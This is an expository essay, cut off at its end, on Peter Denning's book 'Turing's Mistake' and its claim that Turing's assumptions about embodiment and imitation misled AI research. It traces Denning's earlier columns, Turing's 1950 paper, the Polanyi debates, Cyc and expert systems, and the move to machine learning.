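# Peter Denning's case that two assumptions of Alan Turing misled AI research

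## Peter Denning's argument and the terms it uses

*Turing's Mistake: Escaping the Yoke of Unintelligent Machines* is a 2026 book in which the American computer scientist Peter J. Denning argues that research on artificial intelligence (AI) took a wrong turn in 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing published a paper on whether machines can think. Denning attributes two assumptions to the paper: that intelligence can exist without a body, and that a machine can show its intelligence by imitating a person in written conversation. He says researchers accepted both and spent three-quarters of a century pursuing human-level intelligence in software, while overlooking the large part of human knowledge that people cannot put into words. He concludes that human-level AI may never arrive, and that the greater danger comes from networks of machines that are less intelligent than people and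 do not share human concerns.

Most of Denning's technical work lies outside AI. The publisher's page for his *Turing's Mistake* describes him as best known for his work on virtual memory, which lets a computer run programs too large for its main memory by moving pieces of them to and from disk. When too many programs compete for space, the machine can spend its time moving pieces instead of computing, a failure called thrashing. Denning's working-set model deals with this by keeping in memory the pieces each program has used recently, and it became the reference standard for memory management. He also helped design and build CSNET, an early network for computer science departments, and the digital library of the ACM, a professional society for computing. In the late 1980s he was at the Research Institute for Advanced Computer Science, at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, and wrote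 a column for *American Scientist* magazine. He later became a distinguished professor at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, the post listed in Arquilla and Denning's *Large Language Models Are Small-Minded*, an article for *The National Interest*.

The book has 146 pages and ten chapters, which run from "Putting Intelligence to the Test" through "The AGI Illusion" to "Escaping the Yoke". Its publisher, Taylor & Francis, quotes it at length in an announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach* (2026), which is the source of the book quotations in the outline below.

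### The argument in steps

1. Intelligence needs no body. Denning takes this to have been the common belief among scientists in 1950, and Turing's paper to reflect it. If it is true, intelligence can arise in software on a digital computer. Denning rejects it in favour of embodiment, the dependence of knowledge or intelligence on having a living body that acts and feels.

2. Imitation is enough to show intelligence. In Turing's imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, a judge converses in writing and tries to tell a machine from a person. Denning denies that a machine's success would confirm that it is intelligent. He blames acceptance of the two assumptions for "the AI mess in which we find ourselves today".

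3. Human intelligence rests on tacit knowledge, which is what people know or can do but cannot fully put into words. Denning divides it into five domains: common sense, daily dealings with other people and with one's surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. The skills domain draws on a distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Knowing how is the ability to do something; knowing that is knowledge of a fact that one can state. Denning's example is a virtuoso violinist who plays beautifully and cannot describe to a pupil how to do it.

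4. Tacit knowledge cannot get into a machine. Denning calls this the representation problem. A computer can work only on data and instructions that someone or something has encoded in a physical form the machine recognises, and tacit knowledge resists encoding. His main historical exhibit is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a database of facts. After 40 years it held 25 million entries. Its purpose was to supply expert systems, programs that apply written rules in order to match a specialist's judgement, with the background they lacked, and Denning says it never made them "smart enough to be experts". Cyc and expert systems both belong to symbolic AI, which works from facts and rules that people write down.

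5. Newer methods do not escape the problem. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, which training adjusts on examples, and not on written rules. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that learns to predict text and then goes through further training to answer questions and carry out tasks. Denning writes that LLMs manipulate words without knowing what the words mean, and that making them larger will not give them the embodied knowledge that people call culture. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in the announcement means human-level intelligence and in general use means AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, therefore stays out of reach.

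6. People and machines cannot read each other. Training leaves a neural network with what Denning calls machine tacit knowledge: things the network has learned and people cannot read out of it. "We are aliens across an uncrossable divide," he writes.

7. Alignment, which means making an AI system act as people intend, may be impossible to achieve reliably, because so much of what people intend depends on context they never state. Here the wording is the publisher's paraphrase of Denning.

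8. The greater threat comes from AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools towards a goal. Denning expects networks of them to develop an intelligence that falls short of the human kind and can still cause people severe problems. He ranks this above a takeover by superintelligent machines. His name for where it could lead is an AI automation singularity, a drift into human subjugation by uncaring automated systems, with no superintelligence involved.

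According to the publisher's blurb for *Turing's Mistake*, reproduced on a German bookseller's page, people can escape by giving up the idea that they are a form of machine and by reawakening care, understanding and respect. Denning believes no machine can have these powers.

These claims do not all depend on one another. Denning could be wrong about both historical claims, that Turing held the two assumptions and that researchers followed them, and still be right about tacit knowledge. His warning about agents also does not depend on his claim about AGI, because careless automation can do harm whether or not more intelligent systems come later.

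Denning's argument rests mostly on the representation problem, where it moves from the claim that people cannot put tacit knowledge into words to the claim that nobody can encode it. His own idea of machine tacit knowledge somewhat weakens that step, because a trained network holds knowledge that nobody can put into words and stores it entirely as numbers.

Denning also makes two separate claims with the violin example. The first is that a machine cannot acquire the skill. The second is that even a robot that learned to imitate skilled players, "having no biological body", could not grasp how a musician feels while playing or how an audience feels while listening. If AGI means a range of abilities, only the first claim counts directly against it. The second would matter to AGI only if some ability depended on grasping these feelings. Denning seems to believe that one does, but this needs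 a separate argument.

### How the view developed

The book follows forty years of columns by Denning on the same subject. His *Will Machines Ever Think?* (1986) reported that a growing number of AI researchers were questioning whether algorithms that manipulate symbols could fully explain intelligent behaviour. He was criticising expert systems, which were what "AI" mostly meant at the time.

Two years later, in *Blindness in Designing Intelligent Systems*, Denning explained what he thought was wrong with expert systems. He used the philosopher Martin Heidegger's distinction between the domain of action and the domain of description, which he took from a book by the computer scientist Terry Winograd and the Chilean engineer and former government minister Fernando Flores. A skilled person acts without deliberating. An observer then describes the action, and the description loses something.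 Because an expert system consists of such descriptions, it fails in situations its designers did not foresee. Denning illustrated this with a baseball robot. A conventional designer would give it sensors to track the pitch, a computer to calculate a trajectory for the bat, and rules matching swings to pitches. But a professional player asked about a home run says something more like "the ball was just hanging in the air". That is useless as a specification, but Denning thought it pointed to a different design, in which the robot swings, watches its own results and builds up experience until it hits home runs regularly. He praised speech recognition systems that learned from samples of speech for the same reason.

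In 1988, Denning objected to rules that people write down, and he suggested learning from experience as a way around the problem. The field later took roughly that approach. The later columns and the book extend the objection to systems that learn, which is a much stronger position and does not follow from the original one.

Denning's *Is Thinking Computable?* (1990) discusses a philosophical dispute. A question is computable if some algorithm, a fixed step-by-step procedure, can answer it. The philosopher John Searle had imagined a man who knows no Chinese but produces fluent Chinese replies by following a rulebook, and argued from this that running a program can never amount to understanding. Paul and Patricia Churchland, also philosophers, answered that a brain is a finite web of neurons obeying physical laws, so a powerful enough computer could simulate it. Both sides agreed that a machine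 could pass the Turing test without having a mind. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that some of the physics in the brain may be non-computable, in which case the Churchlands' simulation would leave something out.

Denning leaned towards Penrose's conclusion, for his own reasons. He argued that people can step outside any interpretation of the world and devise another, while an algorithm is a fixed interpretation. If a programmer adds rules for switching interpretations, those rules are also a fixed interpretation. He also wrote that people often have a bodily sense of a new idea before they can express it, and that machines, "which are programmed inside language", seem unable to act outside it. He was already drawing on embodiment and tacit knowledge, though he did not yet use those terms. His argument about interpretations is weaker than it looks, because he assumed that human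 interpreting does not itself follow some underlying procedure, an assumption the Churchlands disputed.

In the same column, Denning predicted that within fifty years many machines would perform tasks that people in 1990 associated with thinking, and that people would still regard them as only machines because ideas about what thinking is would have changed. The first half of the prediction has held up well. The second half is a problem for the later argument, because if people redefine thinking whenever a machine meets the old definition, their refusal to call a machine intelligent is weak evidence of what the machine lacks.

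In *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019), an *American Scientist* article, Denning and Ted Lewis tried to avoid defining intelligence and instead ranked machines by what they can learn. Level 0 is plain automation, which learns nothing. Levels 1 to 4 are, in order, rule-based systems, networks that learn from examples labelled by a trainer, machines that improve without a trainer, and large collections of interacting agents. Level 5 is for machines that are creative on their own, and level 6 is for machines that think, understand and are self-aware. No machine had reached level 5 or 6, and Denning and Lewis drew the "tantalizing—though likely unpopular" conclusion that human intelligence is not computable.

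A reader, A. Louise Perkins, objected in a letter that the magazine printed with a reply as *Hierarchy of Learning* (2020). Perkins pointed out that the lower levels describe methods while the top two describe goals, and asked how a creative machine differs from one that learns without supervision and learns enough to become creative. Denning and Lewis conceded that the levels overlap and that the top two are "a little different". They added that no one knows whether machines at those levels can be built. That reply is hard to reconcile with the article's conclusion. A level that was empty in 2019 may not stay empty, and if nobody knows whether anyone can fill it, the hierarchy has not shown that intelligence is beyond computation.

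Denning made the case from 2022 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a column he wrote with John Arquilla that December, is about the background that people find too obvious to state. They argued that machines cannot read this background, and that a neural network cannot adjust to a new situation in time because its internal rules stay fixed once training ends. They recommended that people and machines work together, with people providing judgement and machines providing speed.

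After ChatGPT appeared, Denning applied the argument to language models. *The Smallness of Large Language Models* (2023) states the representation problem almost in its final form: people can put into machines only knowledge that strings of bits can represent, and a description of a skill does not confer the skill. Denning added an analogy from mathematics. Every computer program is a finite string of symbols, so one could in principle list all programs, and mathematicians call such a collection countable. The set of all mathematical functions is uncountable, meaning that no list can contain them all. Almost all functions therefore have no program that computes them. The mathematics is right, but it gives no reason to think that any human skill lies outside the functions that programs can compute.

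The 2024 column *Can Machines Be in Language?*, which Denning wrote with B. Scot Rousse, uses much of the same vocabulary as the publisher's quotations from the book. It describes care, the sense that some things matter and others do not, as basic to human life and absent from machines. It cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell, and Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus's account of how a beginner who follows explicit rules becomes an expert who acts without them. Its passage on Cyc is almost identical to the one quoted from the book. On the central question, though, the column is more cautious. It says that because people are mostly unaware of their tacit knowledge and cannot write about it, "it seems unlikely" that a machine could infer it from text.

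The column also accepts that some LLMs can pass the Turing test. In the book, Denning writes that LLMs will not attain the test's objective, which he describes as demonstrating machine thought indistinguishable from human thought. These statements are compatible only if passing the test is different from attaining its objective, a distinction Denning wants to make.

Denning's view of the danger changed more than his view of machines. In the 2023 column, he told readers to stop worrying about sentient machines ending humanity. His main worry was text that nobody could trust. *In Large Language Models We Trust?* (June 2025) returned to that worry and argued that trust between people rests on competence, sincerity and care, and that engineers can test a machine for counterparts of competence and sincerity but not of care. The phrase "AI automation singularity" appears in the September 2025 column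 *Three AI Futures*.

### How strong the claim is, and how readers received it

The texts differ on whether the barrier is permanent. The blurb states that machines can never know tacit knowledge, but its next sentence makes a different claim, that the seekers of AGI "have a long wait ahead". The headline on the publisher's announcement says AGI "may be forever out of reach", while the text beneath it calls the barrier unbreachable. The columns are often milder. *The Smallness of Large Language Models* allows that future machines may manage some of the human activities it lists, and *Three AI Futures* says only that people do not yet know how to describe and represent certain kinds of knowledge so that a computer can process them. That last version is the easiest to defend. To justify "never", Denning would have to show that no future method could work, and pointing to the failure of past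 methods does not show this.

Press coverage mostly presented the stronger version. The news site ScienceDaily carried the story on 13 July 2026. *Το λάθος του Άλαν Τούρινγκ* ("Alan Turing's mistake"; Mavraganis, 2026), published the next day in the Greek edition of HuffPost, presented Denning's argument as a challenge to the foundations of AI. On 17 July, the Taiwanese technology site TechNews published *圖靈假設一開始就錯了？* (2026), whose headline has Denning saying bluntly that AI can never master human tacit knowledge. These stories all appeared before the e-book *Turing's Mistake* was due out, which a bookseller's listing gave as about 28 July.

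The book has received little independent assessment. Sandle (2026), in the Digital Journal review *Has AI been chasing the wrong dream since Alan Turing?*, presents the book as raising the question of which parts of human intelligence people should not mistake for computation. The three endorsements on the publisher's page come from a business author, a retired World Bank executive and a retired surgeon. No AI researcher appears to have published a reply to the book.

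## What Turing wrote about bodies and imitation

Denning traces both assumptions to one 28-page paper, Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing opened with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it within a paragraph. He thought that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he considered absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

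### The imitation game

In the first version of Turing's imitation game, an interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman and questions them by teleprinter to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In a later passage, a man takes over the woman's part. Historians still disagree about whether the machine ever had to pass for a woman, but the answer does not affect Denning's argument.

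Turing chose conversation because it lets the interrogator bring up almost any field of human activity. In his sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, the sum of two numbers and a chess move. The answer to the sum comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by 100.

Turing forecast that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. The computers would need about a billion binary digits of storage, or 125 megabytes. The Manchester machine he worked with had about 165,000 binary digits. Promoters of practical tests later took up this version of the game. Turing gave the implied 30 per cent error rate as a prediction of how far machines would have got by 2000, though it is easily read as a pass mark. His rules judge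 the machine by comparing how often it fools the interrogator with how often a man does.

Turing himself also raised the objection that the game weights the odds against the machine, just as a man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose because it thought differently from a person. Turing called this objection very strong and did not rebut it. He just said that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well, so only success in the game counts as evidence.

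### Criterion or thought experiment

The philosopher Jack Copeland takes that concession as proof that Turing was not defining thinking. In his introduction to the paper in *The Essential Turing*, Copeland (2004) reads the game as a "criterion", to use Turing's word. Success in the game is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary. Copeland compares it to breathing without help, which is enough to show that someone is alive, although a person can be alive without it.

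Turing defended treating success in the imitation game as sufficient in his reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, a Manchester neurosurgeon. Jefferson had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that if we could know whether a machine thinks only by being the machine, we could know whether another person thinks only by being that person, and people do not normally live by that rule. Examiners already use oral questioning to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined a machine defending its own sonnet under such questioning, explaining that "a spring day" would not scan and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. He doubted that Jefferson would call such answers an easy contrivance.

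Denning's remark that a robot could not grasp how a violinist feels is close to Jefferson's demand, and Turing's reply to Jefferson applies equally to it. The reply makes it awkward to deny that a machine understands if it answers well under long questioning. It does not establish that the machine feels anything, and Turing granted that there was some mystery about consciousness.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and the AI pioneer John McCarthy objected in 1956 that a machine could in principle win the game without thinking, by looking up its replies in an enormous table of all possible conversations. Copeland answers that no real computer could store such a table and search it in a reasonable time, so the objection defeats the game as a definition of thinking but not as a practical test. That seems right, though it means accepting that what happens inside the machine matters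 and that conversation is only evidence of it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was comfortable with that position. In *Turing's Brainchild*, he called the game "just scientific" because thinking, whatever it is, should have observable effects.

In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), the historian Bernardo Gonçalves doubts that Turing was specifying an experiment. He counts four versions of the game: man against woman, machine against woman, machine against man, and machine against machine. Turing also never stated how many interrogators a sound result would need. An experimenter would fix such conditions, but the physicist Ernst Mach called varying them the basic method of thought experiments. Gonçalves adds that "imitation" was already a mathematical idea for Turing. A universal computer can imitate any other digital machine, given enough storage and the right program,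 and the game is about whether it could also imitate a brain. Turing's friend Robin Gandy remembered Turing's paper as "propaganda", meant to persuade people to take intelligent machines seriously, and recalled him reading passages aloud with a giggle.

Turing's text partly supports each side. He responds to the suggestion that someone run the experiment straight away by saying that the question is whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well. But he also writes that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment. Gonçalves claims that nobody has ever seen a practical Turing test, because Turing ruled out machines specially prepared for the game. That claim is hard to reconcile with a passage in which a machine "programmed for playing the game" makes deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to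 confuse the interrogator. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing expects a learning machine to be fallible without any coaching, and he doesn't explain how the two passages fit together.

Denning's second assumption is that playing the imitation game well would count in favour of calling a machine intelligent. The game depends on this assumption even as a thought experiment, so the dispute matters less for Denning than it might. Turing did not hold the converse, that a thinking machine must resemble a person. Around June 1951 he wrote to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley that nobody would ever make a man that way, and that a thinking machine would "just be another species of the thinking genus". Denning describes the test's objective as machine thought that nobody can distinguish from human thought, which does not fit that letter well.

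### A brain without a body

Turing's beliefs about bodies are less clear. Players in the imitation game communicate by teleprinter, so the judge cannot see them, and Turing thought this had the advantage of drawing "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities. He saw little point in covering a thinking machine with artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise it for failing to shine in beauty competitions. But these remarks are about what a judge should ignore, and a machine might still need a body to become intelligent.

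At the end of the paper, Turing asked how a machine could become intelligent. He estimated that sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might finish programming it by hand in fifty years. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. This child machine would have no legs and possibly no eyes, but that did not worry him much. He thought the case of Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, showed that education can take place wherever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

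Keller is a weak example for the argument that intelligence needs no body, because she had a body and learned language by touch. Her case shows only that a person can do without two of the senses.

On the last page of his paper, Turing suggested two ways to start work on machine intelligence. One was to begin with a very abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing things out and naming them. He wrote that he did not know which was right and that people should try both. Earlier in the paper, he allowed that a machine's inability to enjoy strawberries and cream, though it sounds frivolous, contributes to other disabilities, such as the difficulty of friendship between people and machines. Denning could have quoted that passage to support his case.

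In 1948 Turing had been more favourable to giving machines bodies. His report *Intelligent Machinery*, written for the National Physical Laboratory, did not appear in print until 1970, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks considers it more important than the famous paper. Brooks's *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* describes Turing's proposal to take a whole man and replace every part with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and mechanical hands. The computer would be far too large for the robot to carry, so it would control the robot from a distance while the robot moved about and learned. Turing called this "probably the 'sure' way" to produce a thinking machine.

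Turing then rejected this plan for a robot as too slow and impractical. He noted that even such a robot would be cut off from food, sex, sport and much else that people care about. He preferred to see what researchers could do with an artificial brain more or less without a body, and listed five fields to try: games such as chess and poker, language learning, translation, cryptography, and mathematics.

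Turing's reasons were practical ones for an engineer in 1948, not objections to embodiment in principle. Brooks concludes that Turing thought the embodied route more likely to succeed. Still, Turing evidently expected something from the five fields, and he would not have expected much if he had believed that intelligence depended on a body. In the same report, he also stresses how much people learn from the culture around them, which he calls "cultural search". Turing therefore had not overlooked culture, which Denning complains that LLMs lack, although he did not connect it with having a body.

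### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Denning's main argument concerns knowledge that people cannot put into words. Turing had to answer a version of it from Michael Polanyi, who later developed the theory of tacit knowledge. Turing and Polanyi were both at the University of Manchester, where the philosopher Dorothy Emmet organised a discussion of minds and machines on 27 October 1949. Jefferson attended, along with the mathematician Max Newman, the zoologist J. Z. Young and others. The Turing biographer Jonathan Swinton writes in *Manchester minds and MIT ones* that they did not get very far.

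Blum (2010) published, in *Michael Polanyi*, the statement Polanyi prepared for the meeting. Polanyi starts from Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. He argued that people who reflect on such a statement can see that it is true, and that the mind therefore does something no machine can do. At the meeting, Newman answered that a definite rule generates these new truths and that a machine can follow it.

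Polanyi's other argument needs no mathematics and is closer to Denning's. He pointed out that attempts in France and Switzerland to bind judges to a strict application of the law had failed, because no explicit rule can settle how it applies to a particular case. He quoted Immanuel Kant's description of judgment as a talent that nobody can teach and that people must practise, and concluded that no machine could embody such a faculty. That conclusion goes beyond the quotation, because a machine that can practise might develop such a talent, and Turing had been talking since 1947 about machines that learn from experience.

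A member of the philosophy department took rough minutes of the discussion, which Copeland edited as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. Turing distinguished the method a person consciously uses to add up a sum on a blackboard from the neural mechanism that operates unconsciously at the same time. Polanyi took him to be suggesting that someone could eventually specify the mind completely, and objected that a mind, unlike a machine, is not fully specifiable. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He said that it would be impossible to discover the program in even quite a simple machine by observing it, and that people are in the same position with the brain.

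Wolfe Mays, a philosopher who was present, later objected that Turing was identifying the mind with the brain, while Polanyi had claimed only that the mind was unspecifiable. Mays described their disagreement fairly. Polanyi thought treating someone as a person already meant accepting functions that nobody had specified, and no discovery about neurons would have changed his view.

Turing returned to the subject in the 1950 paper, under the heading "The Argument from Informality of Behaviour". He agreed that nobody can write a set of rules for what a person should do in every situation. For example, a driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault may make both appear together, and deciding to stop may lead to further difficulty. Turing disagreed with the inference that people therefore cannot be machines.

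Turing's reply separates rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct, such as "stop if you see red lights", is a precept that a person can be aware of and act on. A law of behaviour is a law of nature as it applies to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". People could lack complete rules of conduct and still be machines, since a machine need not consult any precepts. A lack of complete laws of behaviour would show that they are not machines, but nobody could establish it, because nobody could ever say that they had searched enough. To show why a failed search proves little, Turing described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next.

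On the representation problem, Turing accepted in 1950 that people cannot write down everything that guides their conduct, but he rejected a conclusion very similar to Denning's. He also expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, which is close to what Denning calls machine tacit knowledge. Turing's reply removes an argument against intelligent machines, but it gives no reason to think that a machine could acquire a violinist's skill. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

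### Whether other scientists agreed

The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, says Turing's stance reflected a belief of the scientific community at the time, but the historical record mostly contradicts this. Gonçalves argues in *Can machines think?* that Turing's 1950 paper was essentially a reply to three critics: Jefferson, Polanyi and the Cambridge physicist Douglas Hartree, who had helped get Britain's early computers built. Hartree publicly objected to the phrase "electronic brain" and held that the designer and operator had to do all the thinking beforehand. In 1946 he had told a newspaper that the fashion for decrying human reason led "straight to Nazism". All three critics were Fellows of the Royal Society and held more senior posts than Turing.

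Turing's own laboratory did not support him either. After Jefferson's lecture he told *The Times* that research at Manchester would be directed to finding out how far the machine could think for itself. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, a website by the biographer Andrew Hodges, describes this as contrary to anything that Newman or the engineer F. C. Williams would have said. Turing did have allies elsewhere, such as the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had suggested in *Cybernetics* (1948) that machines could learn. But Turing thought it would take until the end of the century before anyone could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", which implies that the belief was not yet common.

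A narrower form of the publisher's statement could still be true. Many scientists may have rejected thinking machines while also regarding thought as separate from bodily life. Hartree objected that machines only follow instructions, and Polanyi argued from logic and judgment without appealing to the body. Only Jefferson came near Denning's point, because he stressed emotion and was interested in how sex hormones affect behaviour. But a dispute among a few people in England is too little evidence to tell how many scientists held both views.

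In 1950 Turing himself held the controversial position that intelligence could arise in a digital computer, so Denning is right to attribute it to him. Denning's first assumption goes too far only if it means that Turing thought bodies were useless. Turing twice proposed giving a machine senses, and he set the idea aside in 1948 for practical reasons. The second assumption is more plainly Turing's, as long as it says that good conversation is enough to show intelligence. He never said that a machine had to imitate people to be intelligent, but he set researchers the task of programming one to play the imitation game well, and he offered the child machine as a way to do it.

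## Whether AI research followed the two assumptions

*True human-level AI may be forever out of reach* quotes Denning's claim that the two assumptions "have shaped much of AI research and development". For this to be true, the assumptions must have affected what researchers worked on, not just been widely shared. The record fits the claim about bodies fairly well and the claim about imitation poorly. But much of the work Denning criticises depended on a separate belief, that people can describe what an intelligent agent knows precisely enough to write it down. Turing doubted this in 1950, when he granted that nobody can write complete rules of conduct.

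### The Dartmouth conjecture

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 towards a two-month study by ten people. They started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

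This conjecture is about description, not bodies, and can be read in two ways. The narrow reading requires someone to describe what an intelligent person knows. The broad reading only requires describing how a learner learns and then letting it learn. Neural networks fit only the broad reading, because their designers can state the training procedure exactly but cannot describe what the networks learn.

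The four proposers did not agree on an approach. Their seven topics for the summer included neural networks, language, abstraction and creativity. Marvin Minsky planned a machine that would connect its own movements with the changes it sensed, build an abstract model of its surroundings, and test solutions in the model before acting. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM complained that programmers had to supply a rule for every contingency and that the machine then followed the rules without common sense. John McCarthy doubted that trial and error applied directly to sensing and movement would ever produce complicated behaviour, and wanted to study how people use language to reason.

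Over the next three decades, the best-known work mostly followed McCarthy's approach. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) objects to the claim this work started from. In *Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that its proposers avoided having to support it by calling it a conjecture, and that they built on an unfounded assumption that learning and intelligence are computable. That seems a little harsh, since one also expects to test a conjecture.

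Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, gave the approach its most definite form in 1976. Their paper *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* defines a physical symbol system as a machine that combines symbols, which are physical patterns, into larger expressions. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy these expressions. An expression designates an object if the machine can use it to affect the object or to make its own behaviour depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes, which the machine can carry out. According to their physical symbol system hypothesis, such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

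The word "sufficient" implies that intelligence does not require a living body. If the hypothesis is true, any large enough symbol system could be intelligent with the right organisation, whatever its material. But Newell and Simon traced this idea to formal logic, Turing's mathematical work of the 1930s on abstract machines, and programming techniques of the mid-1950s, not to the imitation game. They also called the hypothesis empirical and said it could be false. Their evidence was a growing list of programs that each handled one kind of task, and the lack of any equally specific rival theory. Neither gives much reason to think that the programs would add up to general intelligence.

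The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* gives a weaker reading of the hypothesis. If the 0s and 1s in a computer's memory count as symbols, the hypothesis means that intelligence can take digital form. People who build neural networks can accept this claim while rejecting symbolic AI, but Denning rejects both.

### Expert systems and Cyc

Expert systems were the main practical product of symbolic AI. Dendral, an early example, took a chemical formula and listed the molecular structures it could represent. Douglas Lenat, who later created Cyc, recalled in Leadership University's *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge* that a typical formula allowed about 43 million structures when only geometry was considered. The programmers asked chemists how they recognised a plausible structure and wrote the answers into the program so that it had fewer to consider.

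Medical systems worked in a similar way. In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Vasant Dhar gives the example of a rule that links unusual paleness to excess bilirubin, a pigment in the blood. When a user reports that a patient is unusually pale, the program uses the rule to propose excess bilirubin as a cause. Expert systems did well in some narrow fields, including mineral prospecting and tax planning. But extracting the rules from specialists could take years, and rules that made sense on their own often produced bad results when combined with many others. To illustrate how little background knowledge the programs had, Lenat told WIRED's *CYC-O* that if you described a rusty car to a medical program, it would diagnose the car with a type of meningitis.

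Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, proposed common sense as the cure for this brittleness. Work on Cyc had begun in 1984. Sample entries in Lenat (1995) include "You have to be awake to eat" and the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Few people write such things down, so Cyc's staff looked for knowledge that ordinary writing leaves unstated. For example, if a sentence says that someone led a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", a reader has to know that horses have heads and barns do not to work out whose head was wet. The staff generalised that knowledge as far as they safely could, in this case to something like "animals have heads", and wrote it in formal logic.

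Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain how a program draws a conclusion from such entries. Suppose that a person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the person is smiling. The program has six relevant entries:

- A daughter is one of a person's children.
- People love their children.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
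- Someone who sees an event knows who is acting and what they are doing.
- People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

The program starts by supposing that the person is not smiling, then combines statements two at a time. The first two entries imply that people love their daughters, and adding the facts of the situation implies that the person loves this daughter. After about six more steps the program reaches a contradiction, so it rejects the supposition and answers yes. It can also print the chain of steps as an explanation. The result is a strong argument rather than a proof because the entries are true only by default. Some parents, for example, do not love their children.

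Counts of Cyc's entries vary, partly because they come from different years. It had about 1 million in 1994 and 24.5 million in 2017, close to the 25 million Denning gives. Liu's *Cyc* puts the total at 30 million after 40 years, and says the project took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Stanford Magazine gave figures of $60 million and 600 person-years for the first 18 years. These sums are modest by recent standards. In Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, the historian Thomas Haigh cites reports that OpenAI spent more than $100 million just on training GPT-4.

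Cyc found some uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) mentions patient searches at the Cleveland Clinic and talks with banks. Lenat had hoped for much more, including a program that would eventually learn by reading on its own. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence, and adds that the secrecy of the company behind it made its progress hard for outsiders to judge.

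Denning concludes that Cyc "validated" his view that people cannot articulate much of what makes them experts. He may be right about the experts, but Cyc had other problems that could explain its failure. People had to write and check every entry by hand, and Cyc had trouble using the entries it had. Lenat admitted, in a note to his article with Marcus, that more than a million queries in a row had reached Cyc's general-purpose reasoning program and run out of time. His staff had quietly switched that program off about ten years earlier and relied on some 1,100 specialised ones. Cyc was failing to reason quickly with facts that people had already put into words, so this problem has little to do with tacit knowledge.

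Still, Lenat and Marcus concede that even English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener, which supports Denning's case. Cyc could hold only what its staff could express. Its failure is therefore good evidence against trying to build common sense from hand-written facts, but weak evidence against machines that learn without anyone writing the facts down.

### From written rules to learning

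Researchers turned towards such machines in the late 1980s and 1990s, as data became plentiful. To predict pneumonia, for example, they could collect the records of patients with and without it and have a program adjust its internal settings to minimize its prediction errors. They no longer had to write the rules, but they still had to decide which features of each case to give the program, and someone had to look at a scan and enter "inflammation". Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, removed much of this work because the network takes in the raw image and learns useful features itself.

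LLMs apply the same approach to text. In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar gives the example of a sentence about a trophy that would not fit into a suitcase because "it" was too small. Earlier versions of ChatGPT identified "it" as the trophy, while later ones correctly identified it as the suitcase. Cyc's staff had spent decades entering this kind of knowledge by hand, but the later models learned enough of it from training to answer correctly.

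So researchers have not followed one path for 75 years, at least in their methods. Neural networks also date back to at least 1958, when the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated one, the perceptron. The change in methods had less effect on the assumption about bodies, so Denning describes recent research more accurately on that point. Developers trained the first LLMs entirely on text, and some of the companies behind them expected to reach AGI in software.

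### Robots and world models

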